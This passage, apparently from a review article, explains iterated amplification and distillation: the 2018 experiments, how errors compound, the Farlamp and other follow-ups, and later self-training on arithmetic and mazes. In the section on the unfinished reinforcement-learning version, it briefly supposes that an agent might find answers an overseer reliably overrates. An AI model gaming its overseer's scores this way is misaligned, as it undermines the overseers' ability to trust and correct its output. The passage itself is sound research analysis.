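The 85% measures how often X agrees with the answers that H′ and X produced together, not how often X is right. The curriculum therefore needs no ground-truth labels, but it could in principle advance while X matches wrong answers. Random errors pose little danger, because X cannot predict them and its score stays low. Predictable errors are more serious. The most obvious is "?", because an agent that always gave that answer could score well at the start without having learned anything about graphs. Christiano and colleagues therefore excluded "?" answers from the calculation.

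X can also score 85% while doing poorly on the hardest questions. In permutation powering, each of the five levels makes up a fifth of the questions. X could pass by matching every target on the four easier levels and only a quarter of the targets for powers 32 to 63. It would then move on to larger permutations and have to improve on the high powers there.

The curriculum controls the size of the context, but not always the depth of the questions. Larger graphs tend to have longer paths, and longer lists of definitions allow longer chains. But from the start, X's questions include powers up to 63, even for permutations of eight elements, and patterns with six wildcards, even when only eight values of f are non-zero.

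Christiano and colleagues describe the curriculum as unrelated to amplification, because supervised learning on correct answers also needed one to learn these tasks in a reasonable time. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical result that helps explain why easier questions matter so much. It studies a related problem in which a network learns to apply k permutations in a row, some given in the input and others hidden, which the network has to learn. The result applies to learners that rely on statistical averages over the data and have limited computation. If they receive only the final answers, the number of examples they need grows like N to a power proportional to k, which quickly becomes impossible.

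A suitable curriculum removes this obstacle. The first stage covers one step, and later stages cover two, four, eight and so on. The number of examples then grows only polynomially in N and k, and the number of layers needed is roughly proportional to log k. H uses the same doubling for powers of a permutation, but the easier questions in the 2025 result come with correct answers, and the 2018 network could see its whole permutation. The comparison suggests that the low powers helped both 2018 networks, the one trained by amplification and the one trained on labels. Those low powers came from the way the researchers chose the questions, not from the curriculum over sizes.

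### Choosing the training questions

X can only help H with subquestions it has been trained on. Suppose the researchers had cared only about powers from 32 to 63 and trained X only on those. To answer them, H would ask X about powers from 16 to 31, which were not in its training set. X's answers would be close to random, and so would the training targets. More training would not help, because no question in the set would be easy enough for H to answer from primitive questions alone.

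The training questions therefore have to include, often enough, every subquestion that H might ask, the subquestions of those, and so on down to the primitive questions. Christiano and colleagues chose the number of binary digits in k first, evenly from two to six, and then filled in the digits after the leading 1 at random. Powers 2 and 3, on which all the others depend, then make up 20% of the questions. If the program had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, they would have made up only about 3%, and just over half of the questions would have been about powers from 32 to 63.

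They treated wildcard search the same way, first choosing the number of wildcards uniformly at random from one to six. Only one pattern has six wildcards, so the answer to a sixth of all questions is the sum of the whole function. Random questions were enough for the other three tasks, because any variable or vertex in a subquestion can also come up as a question itself. The graph tasks also had to include helper questions, such as finding the first vertex on a path, even though the final goal was only a distance or a label.

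The choice of questions also affects what X learns best, because a network has limited capacity and more of it goes to questions that come up often in training. Too many easy questions leave less capacity for the hard ones, but too few make the targets for the hard ones unreliable.

This was manageable because the researchers wrote the splitting rules themselves and could work out in advance which subquestions would arise. Christiano and colleagues expected it to be harder in realistic settings, where the designer starts with a set of questions people care about and must build a suitable training set around them. In their transit example, one line of subquestions leads to costs, then the trade-off between present and future spending, and then interest rates on debt. An agent trained only on transit designs would be unprepared for the question about interest rates. A designer could collect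 the subquestions people ask and add them to the training set, but would still have to decide how often each kind should appear.

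## What the 2018 Experiments Found

On all five tasks, an agent trained by amplification became about as accurate as one trained on ground-truth labels. Christiano and colleagues reported that amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. They had not expected amplification to learn as fast as supervised learning, and OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information rather than surpassing it. The paper presents the comparison as learning curves and does not give final percentages.

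### Testing on a mix of sizes

The amplification and supervised runs could be at different stages of the curriculum, training on problems of different sizes. To compare them, Christiano and colleagues tested both on the same mix of held-out problems. A third had size 64, a third had size 8, and the rest had sizes spread evenly in between. Including small problems made progress measurable early in training, when the largest ones were still too hard.

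An average over such a mix can hide a weakness. A network that solved every smaller problem but only 70% of those at size 64 would still score 90%. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the curves looked essentially the same, and would reach similar maximum accuracies, on the hardest problems encountered so far, so a large hidden failure at size 64 is unlikely.

Failures on particular kinds of question are harder to rule out. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found a clear one in a network trained in the same way to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. To make a training target for a long string, a program joined two shorter strings and kept the longer of the two runs that the network had found in them. The trained network's accuracy averaged 97.6% on strings of 11 to 83 digits, but fell almost to zero when the longest run crossed the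 join and was three digits longer than any run on either side. The rule could only return a run from one of the two parts, so training never gave the network a correct target for such a case. The faulty comparison in the printed shortest-path rule could cause a similar failure, and an average over all graph questions might not reveal it.

### Computation and data

The extra computation comes from producing the training targets. Generating each question-answer pair requires calls to X and H′, which together take about as long as training X on that pair roughly ten times. Christiano and colleagues generated pairs and trained X in parallel, so training took no more wall-clock time than supervised learning.

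The factor of two depends on reusing each pair. If X trained on every pair only once, producing the pairs would take about ten times as much computation as training on them, so the total would be about eleven times that of training alone. Reuse reduces the computation, but X then trains partly on targets that an earlier, less accurate version of itself helped to make.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The overseer program H had to answer far fewer queries over a whole training run:

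| Task | Queries to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Even for shortest path, there were at least 400 times as many labels as queries. The two graph tasks probably needed the most queries because their rules have more branches and H′ must learn when each applies.

Queries and labels are different kinds of data, though. Anyone supplying a label for σ⁶³(3) has to solve the whole problem by working out where 3 ends up after 63 applications of the permutation. H only needs the splitting rule to answer a query, because the answer just shows how to proceed, for example by asking for σ³¹(3) first. The method therefore needs less outside help, but X did not learn from fewer examples. At full size, 100,000 batches of 3,200 questions contain 320 million questions. If X uses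 each question-answer pair about ten times, that is still around 32 million different pairs, or somewhat fewer because the problems were smaller early in training.

Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more queries, because H′ might then have to be a high-quality language model.

### Accuracy at each depth

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy separately for each recursion depth. The amplified system's accuracy on second and third powers rises first and quickly approaches 100%. X's accuracy on the same powers rises next, then the amplified system's on powers 4 to 7, and so on up to X's on powers 32 to 63.

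X trails the amplified system at every depth, and performance at each depth trails performance at the depth below. The curves drop each time the curriculum introduces larger permutations, because the graphs show performance only on the largest size reached so far.

The first curve is useful evidence about H′. X plays no part in those answers, so any errors would have to come from H′, and soon there were almost no errors. But powers have one of the simplest rules of the five tasks, and the paper has no such graph for the other four.

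Shin and colleagues used a different method to measure how much accuracy is lost in distillation. They trained small Transformers to find routes through single rooms, then joined the predicted routes to make training targets for grids of up to 13 connected rooms. After 12 rounds of training, the network solved 80.9% of grids with two or more rooms in one step. The starting network solved 88.6% when it handled each room separately and a program joined the routes. The difference was much larger for grids of 13 rooms, where the trained network solved 47.0% and the starting network solved 76.5%.

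### How errors could compound

A simple calculation shows how fast small losses could add up. Suppose that X fails to learn a correct target with probability e, independently each time, and that a target is correct only if two subanswers from the level below are correct. If p(d) is X's accuracy at depth d, then

p(d) = (1 − e) × p(d − 1)²

At depth 1, H′ needs only lookups, so p(1) = 1 − e. Accuracy is then (1 − e)³ at depth 2 and (1 − e)⁷ at depth 3. In general,

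p(d) = (1 − e)^(2ᵈ − 1)

The exponent is the number of answers in the full tree of subquestions, with one at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on.

| Depth | Powers of σ | Answers in the tree | Accuracy if e = 1% | Accuracy if e = 0.34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 1 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 3 | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 7 | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 15 | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 31 | 73% | 90% |

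With a 1% loss at each distillation, X would get more than a quarter of the deepest questions wrong. To reach 90% accuracy at depth 5, X could lose no more than about 0.34% at each distillation, and each further level would roughly halve that limit. At depth 10, the limit would be about 0.01%.

Compounding on this scale would probably have shown up in the 2018 results. The supervised network trained on correct targets at every depth, so with the same 1% loss it would score 99% at each one, while the amplified agent would average about 90% across the five depths. Since the two networks reached similar accuracy, either the real loss was well below 1% or the formula overestimates how much errors compound.

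The formula assumes that errors are independent, which matters a lot over several levels. For e = 1%, accuracy at depth 5 would be about 95% if the two subanswers were always wrong together, and about 70% if they were never wrong together. Shin and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten components, each 90% accurate. The combined answer is correct on 90% of problems if all ten components fail on the same ones, but on none if they all fail on different ones.

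In the grid experiment, the errors were close to independent. When the starting network got 21.4% of individual rooms wrong, 38.1% of the combined routes through two rooms were wrong, and independent errors would give 38.2%. When it got 5.3% of rooms wrong, the measured and predicted figures were both 10.3%. But a program generated those rooms separately, whereas the two subquestions about σ⁶³ concern the same permutation and the same power, so a permutation that is hard for X could easily make both answers wrong.

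The formula also uses the same e at every depth. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies a similar calculation to puzzles that a model solves one move at a time, and warns that the error rate may rise as the model reaches situations less like those it trained on. In amplification, e may well grow with depth for a different reason: X has to fit more computation into a single step. The same paper treats independence as an optimistic assumption because one mistake makes the next more likely. The example of the ten components suggests the opposite, because for a given average error rate, mistakes that cluster together leave more problems with no mistakes at all.

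A wrong subanswer can still lead to a correct result. In sequential assignments, if f is a random table of values from 1 to 8, a wrong input still gives the right output about one time in eight. With permutations, a single wrong subanswer always makes the result wrong, because a permutation never sends two different numbers to the same number.

Finally, the agent can in principle be more accurate than its targets. Shin and colleagues prove that the agent's error rate can differ from that of its targets by no more than the share of questions on which the two disagree. For example, if 5% of the targets are wrong and the agent matches 98% of them, the agent must be wrong on between 3% and 7% of questions. It can reach the lower end when the errors are scattered at random, because it cannot predict them and may give the correct answer instead. The 2018 agent stayed less accurate than the amplified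 system. Follow-up work in 2019 and 2020 injected errors on purpose to examine whether an agent could be more accurate than its targets.

### What "without labels" meant

OpenAI announced that amplification had matched supervised learning "without ever seeing the ground truth labels". Evans and colleagues said the shortest-path agent had labelled examples for only the smallest problems. The two descriptions are compatible. When an edge runs directly from x to y, H looks it up and returns a distance of 1, which is in effect a correct label obtained from a primitive question. The same happens with second and third powers. X never received an outside answer to any question that needed more than lookups.

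In the 2018 experiments, the primitive answers were always right, which was a considerable advantage. Shin and colleagues took networks that differed in how well they solved single rooms and trained them all the same way on grids. A network that started at 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.

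Looking up a value such as σ(3) also takes a program almost no computation, and the table of queries leaves these lookups out. Under the rule for powers, H′ makes about 0.9 lookups per training target on average, so a full run involves tens of millions of them. OpenAI's example of a small task for a person was deciding whether a line in a log file is suspicious. Nobody could make that judgement tens of millions of times, so a network would have to learn it from examples and would sometimes be wrong.

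Apart from the apparent misprint in one rule and its side effect, the splitting rules were correct too. Shin and colleagues tested a faulty rule. They split long numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks separately and joined the results, which fails whenever a carry crosses from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks add up to 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. A network trained on all the answers this rule produced averaged 33.5% on sums of 8 to 23 digits. The average rose to 93.7% when the researchers removed every example with a carry between blocks, which they could do only because they knew exactly where the rule failed.

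The mix of training questions and the preliminary tuning on correct labels also drew on knowledge of the tasks. Because of the tuning, amplification began with a network that was already known to be able to learn such tasks. The tuning does not make the comparison unfair to the supervised network, since settings chosen for supervised learning would, if anything, favour that network.

### Controls that the paper does not report

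Christiano and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Because X helps produce its own training targets, an unlucky start could send training in the wrong direction. The published curves do not show how often this happens, or whether a small difference between the two methods would appear again in a second run.

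They also report no tests on problems larger than 64, the maximum size in training, so we can't tell whether the method would work on larger ones. Shin and colleagues did test beyond the training range, using a language model that wrote chains of text-processing commands. It trained on chains of two to four commands and reached 82.6% on chains of six. This is encouraging for training on combined answers in general, but it is weak evidence about the 2018 networks, which started with no prior training.

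A run with the exact program H in place of H′ would have separated the errors caused by H′ from those caused by X or by the rule itself. The depth curves partly make up for the lack of such a run on permutation powering, where H′ was almost perfect on the lowest powers. For the graph tasks, whose rules include random choices and several checks, a reader cannot tell how much H′ reduced accuracy.

Another useful comparison would have been a network that started with the same information but had no splitting rule, and so trained on its own direct answers to harder questions. Shin and colleagues ran this control for grids and addition. Networks that had learned single rooms, or sums of up to seven digits, scored 0% on every larger size after the final round.

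## Follow-Up Work in 2019 and 2020

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented iterated amplification. They proposed three projects to extend it, covering school mathematics, the execution of computer programs, and spending more computation on harder questions. In a short online summary, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), they said that these were proposals. As of June they were not working on any of them, and anyone who took one up would still have to choose an objective, a dataset and a model.

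### One model for many kinds of split

Evans and colleagues wanted to replace the separate 2018 networks, which were trained from scratch for each task, with one model that learned many ways of splitting questions. They treated answering a simple question, splitting a hard one and combining the answers as tasks of turning one string of text into another. A single network could then learn to do the work of both X and H′.

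Another goal was to use amplification after training, since a trained agent can still take part in an amplified system. Suppose X has learned powers of a permutation up to 63 and is asked for σ¹⁰⁰(x). Its direct answer would probably be wrong because it has never practised such a high power. An overseer could instead ask X for σ⁵⁰(x) and then for σ⁵⁰ of the result, both of which X has practised. This takes more computation than answering directly, just as AlphaZero uses more computation when it searches before each move in a match instead of playing its network's first choice.

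The mathematics project would have tried amplification on a public dataset of school problems covering algebra, differentiation, probability and number theory. A supervised Transformer with 30 million weights had already reached 76% on problems like those in its training set, but only 50% on problems with quantities outside the training range. Evans and colleagues hoped amplification would help most with the out-of-range problems.

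In one example, g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x × g(x) + 3x³, and the task is to find the derivative of f at x = 1. The overseer first asks for f as a polynomial, which is 3x³ + x² − 2x. It then asks for the derivative, 9x² + 2x − 2, and finally for its value at 1, which is 9. Each subproblem needs only the previous result, but expanding, differentiating and substituting are different skills, whereas the halving rule for permutations never required a change of skill.

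A program had generated the dataset by joining smaller problems together, so Evans and colleagues suggested running it in reverse to produce these splits. For example, one question is whether j/6 × (−14) is a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself), given j = −5 − 28. The reversed program could split this into finding j (−33), then the value of the expression (77), and then whether 77 is composite (yes, 7 × 11). The researchers were unsure whether such steps would be the right size for training. People could also supply splits, but their usual way of solving a problem may not produce the most useful ones, so experts might need training for the job.

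They also proposed a control that the 2018 experiments lacked, in which a second model would receive the same example splits and learn to write out both the split and the answer, without amplification. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from the richer training data and not from the cycle of amplification and distillation.

### Programs and variable computation

The project on program execution would have built on neural programmer-interpreters, which are networks that learn from records of a program's steps. Earlier researchers had mostly wanted a network to reproduce those steps. Evans and colleagues proposed using the steps as splits and then distilling the whole computation into a single call. They expected this to be difficult because a network's errors usually grow on inputs unlike its training data, which would cause trouble both during and after training.

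They thought purely functional programs would suit the method best. A function's result in such a program depends only on its inputs, so a copy of the model could answer a subquestion without knowing what the other copies had done. They did not expect the network to outperform the original program on ordinary algorithms. They also questioned whether perfect accuracy on a narrow task such as sorting was the right goal, since a network that learned many algorithms, or usually worked on much larger inputs, might be more useful.

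The project on variable computation aimed to combine the two ways of answering a question that iterated amplification produces. A single call to the model is fast but may be wrong, while splitting the question is slower but usually more accurate. The system would try the fast way first and then decide whether to use the slow one as well. If the slow way takes 30 calls and one question in ten needs it, the system makes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 calls per question.

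This works only if the system can tell which answers to doubt. One option was a calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Evans and colleagues cited earlier research that found modern networks were poorly calibrated by default, though a simple correction helped. If a network is confident in a wrong answer, it will not trigger the slow process. Another option was to run both processes on every training question and train the system to choose between them.

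The same decision could save computation during training. Once the model answers a class of questions perfectly, those questions no longer need to be split.

### Two limits of distillation

A slow process would have little use after training if distillation always worked. Evans and colleagues used their multiplication example, which they never ran, to explain why it can fail. To find 384 × 19, a model that has learned addition, simple products and the rules for splitting works out:

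384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19

300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700

84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596

The answer is 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296. At first the model also has to split products such as 80 × 19, until every remaining piece is a fact it has learned. If every round of training succeeded, it could eventually answer 79,332 × 2,927 in a single call.

In practice, the network may be too weak, like the small one that cannot learn multiplication even from correct answers. Numbers below a million form a trillion pairs, far too many to memorize. A digit in the middle of a product can also depend on six digit products and on everything carried from the columns to its right. Amplification generally makes learning harder because the model trains on its own answers. When an amplified model fails, researchers therefore need to know whether the same network can learn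 the task from correct labels. If it cannot, they can learn little about the splitting rule from the failure. The supervised runs in 2018 provided this check.

The other limit, the exponential growth of the tree of calls, applies to any model, but a single call can still succeed when a shortcut exists. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes only 36 single-digit products and some addition, so a large enough network might do it in one call. The five tasks from 2018 also have efficient algorithms, so X never had to compress an exponential amount of unavoidable work, and its success on them is weak evidence about problems without a shortcut.

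An imperfect result can still be valuable. AlphaZero's network does not play perfect chess, which would require examining an astronomical number of continuations. But Evans and colleagues note that it plays impressively by human standards, and far better with search.

### Getting the code to run

Christiano and Shlegeris released their code under an open-source licence but warned that nobody should expect it to run. They did not intend it for reproducing the results and did not plan to maintain it.

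William Saunders, one of the three researchers behind the 2019 proposals, adapted the code and added a satisfiability task, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A natural way to split the problem is to set one variable to true in one subproblem and to false in another. The formula can be satisfied if either subproblem can. Splitting on all 30 variables of a 30-variable formula gives more than a billion cases, and no known method solves all satisfiability problems in polynomial time. The task could therefore test the exponential limit more directly than the original five tasks.

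Saunders also added an option to use a Universal Transformer, a network that applies the same layer repeatedly and can vary the number of repetitions depending on the input. This fits the proposal on variable computation. The additions came with little explanation, and Richard Möhn, who worked on the code next, could only refer other users to its revision history.

Möhn, a software developer in Japan, updated the code, documented parts of it and made it run on an ordinary computer. His smallest model reached nearly 100% accuracy on small permutation-powering problems after about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 25 minutes without a graphics processor. The 2018 runs were far longer and used much larger problems.

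This confirms that someone else can get the training loop to work, at least at a very small scale. It is not an independent replication, because Möhn started from the original code and would have inherited any mistakes in it. The result also covers only one of the five tasks.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Möhn wanted to use the code to study an overseer that sometimes fails. The hand-written program H had always followed its rule correctly, but a person would sometimes make mistakes. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn set out to learn when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. "Farlamp" stands for "failures in RL-based (reinforcement learning-based) amplification". Christiano funded the project.

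If an answer depends on ten independent decisions, each wrong 1% of the time, it is wrong 9.6% of the time. Christiano raised this problem of compounding errors in 2016 and suggested pairing amplification with reliability amplification, which turns a system that usually works into a slower one that fails much less often.

The simplest version is a majority vote. If three copies each fail with probability ε, independently, and always give the same wrong answer when they fail, the vote is wrong with probability

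3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The chance that at least one of ten voted decisions is wrong is then about 0.3%, so the combined system is more reliable than a single copy, although it needs 30 calls instead of ten. For ε = 5%, that chance is about 7%, so the combined system is less reliable. The two are equally reliable when ε is a little above 3%.

Voting becomes harder when a question has many good answers. In 2016, Christiano proposed that three copies discuss the problem, each suggest an answer, and vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. Two sound copies can outvote a faulty one if they recognize each other's suggestions as good. But suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks at random, and none can judge the others' choices. Then the three suggestions usually all differ, and voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%.

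### How a student can beat its teacher

Möhn asked whether iterated amplification needs such a step, because distillation might remove some errors without it. Suppose the overseer makes a random error on one target in ten. For σ⁵(3), whose correct answer in the earlier example is 4, about nine targets in ten would be 4 and the rest would be scattered over other numbers. A network trained on these targets learns to give 4 a probability of about 90%, so it is right every time if it answers with its most probable choice. X seldom sees the same question twice, but it can still learn the rule behind most of the targets. H′ can filter out some of H's errors in the same way before they reach X.

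In February 2020, Möhn reported that the agent became more reliable than its overseer. The agent was the copy of X with averaged weights, and the overseer was the amplified system that produced the training targets. In the 2018 curves, X had trailed the amplified system at every depth. These results are compatible because an amplified system with no added failures makes few random errors for distillation to remove.

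Möhn found this encouraging but warned that the experiments yielded few insights. They used a tiny model on easy tasks. Most of the other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because he made mistakes setting up the runs.

Beating the amplified system at one depth also doesn't guarantee reliable answers at greater depths. Let r be the chance that the overseer spoils a target, and let s be the share of wrong targets that X learns to reproduce. If each target depends on two independent subanswers and X learns every correct target, its error rate at depth d is

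ε(d) = s × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − ε(d − 1))²]

with ε(0) = 0 for primitive questions. For r = 1%, this gives:

| Share of wrong targets that X reproduces | Error rate at depth 1 | Error rate at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 100% | 1% | 27% |

In every row except the last, X is more reliable than the system that teaches it. But each split roughly doubles the error rate, so distillation has to remove more than half of the errors to stop them from building up. Möhn's finding implies that distillation removed some errors, but not that it removed more than half.

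X can learn systematic errors, however. An overseer that always forgot the extra application of σ when the power is odd would answer σ⁵(3) with σ⁴(3), which is 1 instead of 4. The mistake would spread through the layers, so X would learn to answer σ³ as σ², σ⁷ as σ⁴ and so on, up to σ⁶³ as σ³². This rule is at least as simple as the correct one, so X could match nearly all its targets and pass the curriculum's 85% threshold while being wrong about most powers.

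Voting would not help either, since all three copies would agree on 1. It can even increase the error rate. If each copy gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time.

X's own errors fall between these extremes. If X gets σ³¹ wrong for a certain kind of permutation, the targets for σ⁶³ on similar permutations will tend to be wrong too, and X may learn the pattern. Randomly injected errors are therefore easier to remove than many of the errors that the training loop produces.

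*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later work by other researchers, introduced a different setting for studying students that outperform their teachers, in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels. The student there starts out more capable than its teacher, whereas in iterated amplification the teacher is built from copies of the student. How best to train a strong model this way was still an open research problem in 2026, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

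### The unfinished reinforcement-learning version

Möhn had planned to convert the code to reinforcement learning and then add overseer failures, but he later decided to test failures in the supervised version first. Christiano and colleagues had listed supervised learning among the simplifications that future work should remove, so the conversion would have been useful even apart from the failure tests.

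Reinforcement learning could change the effect of overseer errors. Suppose the amplified system scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but swaps the two scores at random 1% of the time. Correct answers then score 0.99 on average and wrong ones 0.01, so an agent that maximizes its average score still does best by answering correctly. But systematic errors could do more harm than in supervised learning, because an agent that tries many answers may find ones the overseer reliably overrates. A direct comparison of the two training methods on the 2018 tasks would have been informative, since researchers could check the answers exactly.

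Möhn never finished the reinforcement-learning version, so the project did not show whether it would work. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explained that Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that his results were not clearly good enough to secure more funding. Two other funds turned him down, and he announced in March 2020 that he was leaving the field.

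### Other attempts

Apart from Möhn's runs, there seems to be no published attempt to repeat the 2018 experiments. In the informal demonstration *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a user split the task of adding up a list of numbers between two instances of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. One returned the first number in the list and the other kept a running total. The user wrote the prompts by hand and did not train GPT-3 on the results, so this was amplification without distillation.

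Others also noticed the lack of follow-up. In a forum question, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, a newcomer noted that much of the introductory material dated from 2018, and took a March 2021 article by Christiano as a sign that he had found problems with the method and moved on to another. A later review, summarized on the web page *ai safety*, noted that little had appeared on iterated amplification since 2018 and 2019. The reviewers argued that the idea had continued under other names and covered several of the most notable approaches in 2024 to aligning AI systems more capable than people.

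## Self-Training on Arithmetic and Mazes, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, researchers were again training networks on the networks' own answers, this time with language-model architectures. The two main studies use methods that closely resemble those of the 2018 paper, but do not cite it. Both test whether a network that has learned to solve short problems can learn to solve longer ones without being given the answers to them.

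### Adding one column at a time

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) trained a language model to add in two ways. In "fast" addition, the model writes the sum immediately. In "slow" addition, it adds the last column and writes out the smaller problem that remains. For 141 + 123, it adds 1 and 3, records 4 as the last digit, and leaves 14 + 12. If the column produces a carry, the smaller problem includes an extra 1.

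This method closely matches amplification and distillation. In amplification, slow addition splits the question, fast addition answers the subquestion (14 + 12 = 26), and putting the 4 back on the end gives 264. Distillation then trains the model to write 264 at once. A single network served as both the agent X and the overseer model H′, as Evans and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Zhang and Parkes compared slow addition to the tree search in AlphaZero.

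The model had 582 million weights and could barely add single digits at first. A program gave it correct examples of both slow and fast addition, for numbers of up to six digits. After that, slow addition was almost perfect on seven-digit numbers, but fast addition was still poor. From then on, the model generated all its new training examples. It learned each length up to 28 digits, and training broke down at 29. The final model still answered at least 98% of 29-digit problems correctly when answering directly, but only 52% of 32-digit problems and none with 35 digits or more. A smaller model started with examples of up to eight digits and reached 24 digits.

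Two checks kept most wrong answers out of the training data. The first was a vote among five guesses. To make a target for an eight-digit sum, the model simplified the problem to seven digits and guessed the full answer, then simplified it to six digits and guessed again, and so on, and the program chose the most common answer. The vote can correct an occasional bad guess or a late mistake, but a mistake in one of the first three simplifications affects at least three of the five guesses, which may then outvote the others. The second check helps in these cases. The model solved a + b and b + a separately, and the program discarded both unless the answers matched.

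Beyond six digits, Zhang and Parkes's model generated both the examples of how to split longer sums and the answers, with no equivalent of the 2018 overseer or its primitive questions. Mistakes in the splits or the answers could therefore enter the next round of training.

### Labels without a splitting step

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues left out the slow method in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). Their six-layer Transformer, with 14 million weights, answered slightly harder problems directly and then trained on its own answers.

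The first experiments used reverse addition, which writes every number with its last digit first. A network trained on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers, trained on those answers along with the original data, and moved on to 18 digits. Adding one digit per round, it reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy. The same procedure extended copying and reversing strings from 10 symbols to more than 120. None of these runs filtered out wrong answers.

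No step in this loop improves on the answers the network would give anyway, so the method works only if a network trained on sums of up to n digits can already solve most sums of n + 1 digits. Training on the new length then enables the network to solve most sums that are one digit longer still.

Reverse addition suits this method because each digit of the answer depends only on one column and the carry from the column before it, however long the numbers are. In the normal order, the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000.

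Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If each round had lost 1% of the previous round's accuracy, only about 43% of the answers would have been correct at the end. The actual result was much better, so small errors do not have to build up. One likely reason is that the original correct sums stayed in the training data throughout.

The network could also handle larger jumps in length as training went on. Lee and colleagues used this to extend multiplication to 10-by-10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they chose the size of each jump by testing the network against correct answers, which would not normally be available for problems nobody can solve.

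### Filtering by length and agreement

Addition in the normal order was less stable. Lee and colleagues started with correct sums of up to 10 digits. Without filtering, performance collapsed within ten rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short because the network had left out digits, so the researchers discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, the network stayed above 98% accuracy for numbers of up to 70 digits. The filter can be applied without the correct answers, but it cannot detect a wrong sum of the right length.

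The network multiplied in written steps. For 59,843 times 841, it wrote the products for 1, 40 and 800 and kept a running total, with all the digits reversed. The researchers supplied correct examples of these steps for numbers of up to five digits. The examples showed the network how to split a multiplication, which the self-training loop had no separate step for. Without written steps, networks generalized too poorly for self-training to work. The network continued to write the steps after training, whereas the 2018 agent learned to answer in one step.

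Even with written steps, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was 13.7% after seven rounds without filtering. The researchers then trained five networks with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Combining the vote with a length filter gave nearly perfect results on 6-by-6 problems after seven rounds and on 9-by-9 problems after 31.

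Agreement helps because there are many ways to get a long multiplication wrong. If each of the five networks independently had a 31% chance of solving any given problem, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems. But almost every answer that passed the vote would be correct, because two networks would rarely make the same mistake in a product of 10 or 11 digits. In reality, some problems are easier for all the networks, so more answers pass, and they come disproportionately from those problems. The 93.3% describes only the answers that passed, and the hardest problems get fewer labels.

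Lee and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came just from having more data. A single network that generated five times as many unfiltered answers did worse than one that generated the usual number. Voting also worked less well when all five networks trained on the same self-generated answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks need to stay different from one another for voting to work, which means training several in parallel.

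### Longer routes through mazes

In the maze task, the network receives a list of connections between numbered points and writes the route from one point to another. The mazes have no loops, so only one route avoids doubling back. Lee and colleagues trained networks on 5 million solved mazes with 30 points and routes of up to nine hops, then added one hop in each round of self-training. Without filtering, the self-generated answers got worse until training collapsed. When three networks had to agree on every answer, they learned routes of up to 30 hops.

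Longer routes required the network to write longer answers but gave it fewer opportunities to take a wrong turn. The program that generated the mazes created the route first and used the remaining points for side branches. A nine-hop route leaves 20 points for side branches, a 25-hop route leaves four, and a 29-hop route leaves none, so the maze becomes a single corridor. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the routes at nine hops and adding three points to the maze each round. With voting, more than 99.7% of the training answers remained correct.

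The researchers also tried an outside checker, which tested whether each move followed a real connection and whether the route ended in the right place. The 2018 overseer made a similar check when it looked up whether an edge existed. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the destination. Agreement among three networks worked about as well as the checker, even though it used no outside information.

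### Error avalanches

Zhang and Parkes used the term "error avalanching" for the way mistakes can build up when each version of a model learns from the previous one. They attributed the end of their training run to accumulated errors.

In experiments on reverse addition, Lee and colleagues compared the accuracy of each round's self-generated training answers with the accuracy of the newly trained network on numbers one digit longer. The network was usually less accurate, so the training data tended to become less accurate from one round to the next.

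They then added errors on purpose after 5 or 20 rounds and continued training for 5 more. Accuracy on longer numbers collapsed only when the amount of error passed a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Changing some of the last three written digits by one, or leaving digits out, did more harm than replacing the whole answer with a random number of the same length.

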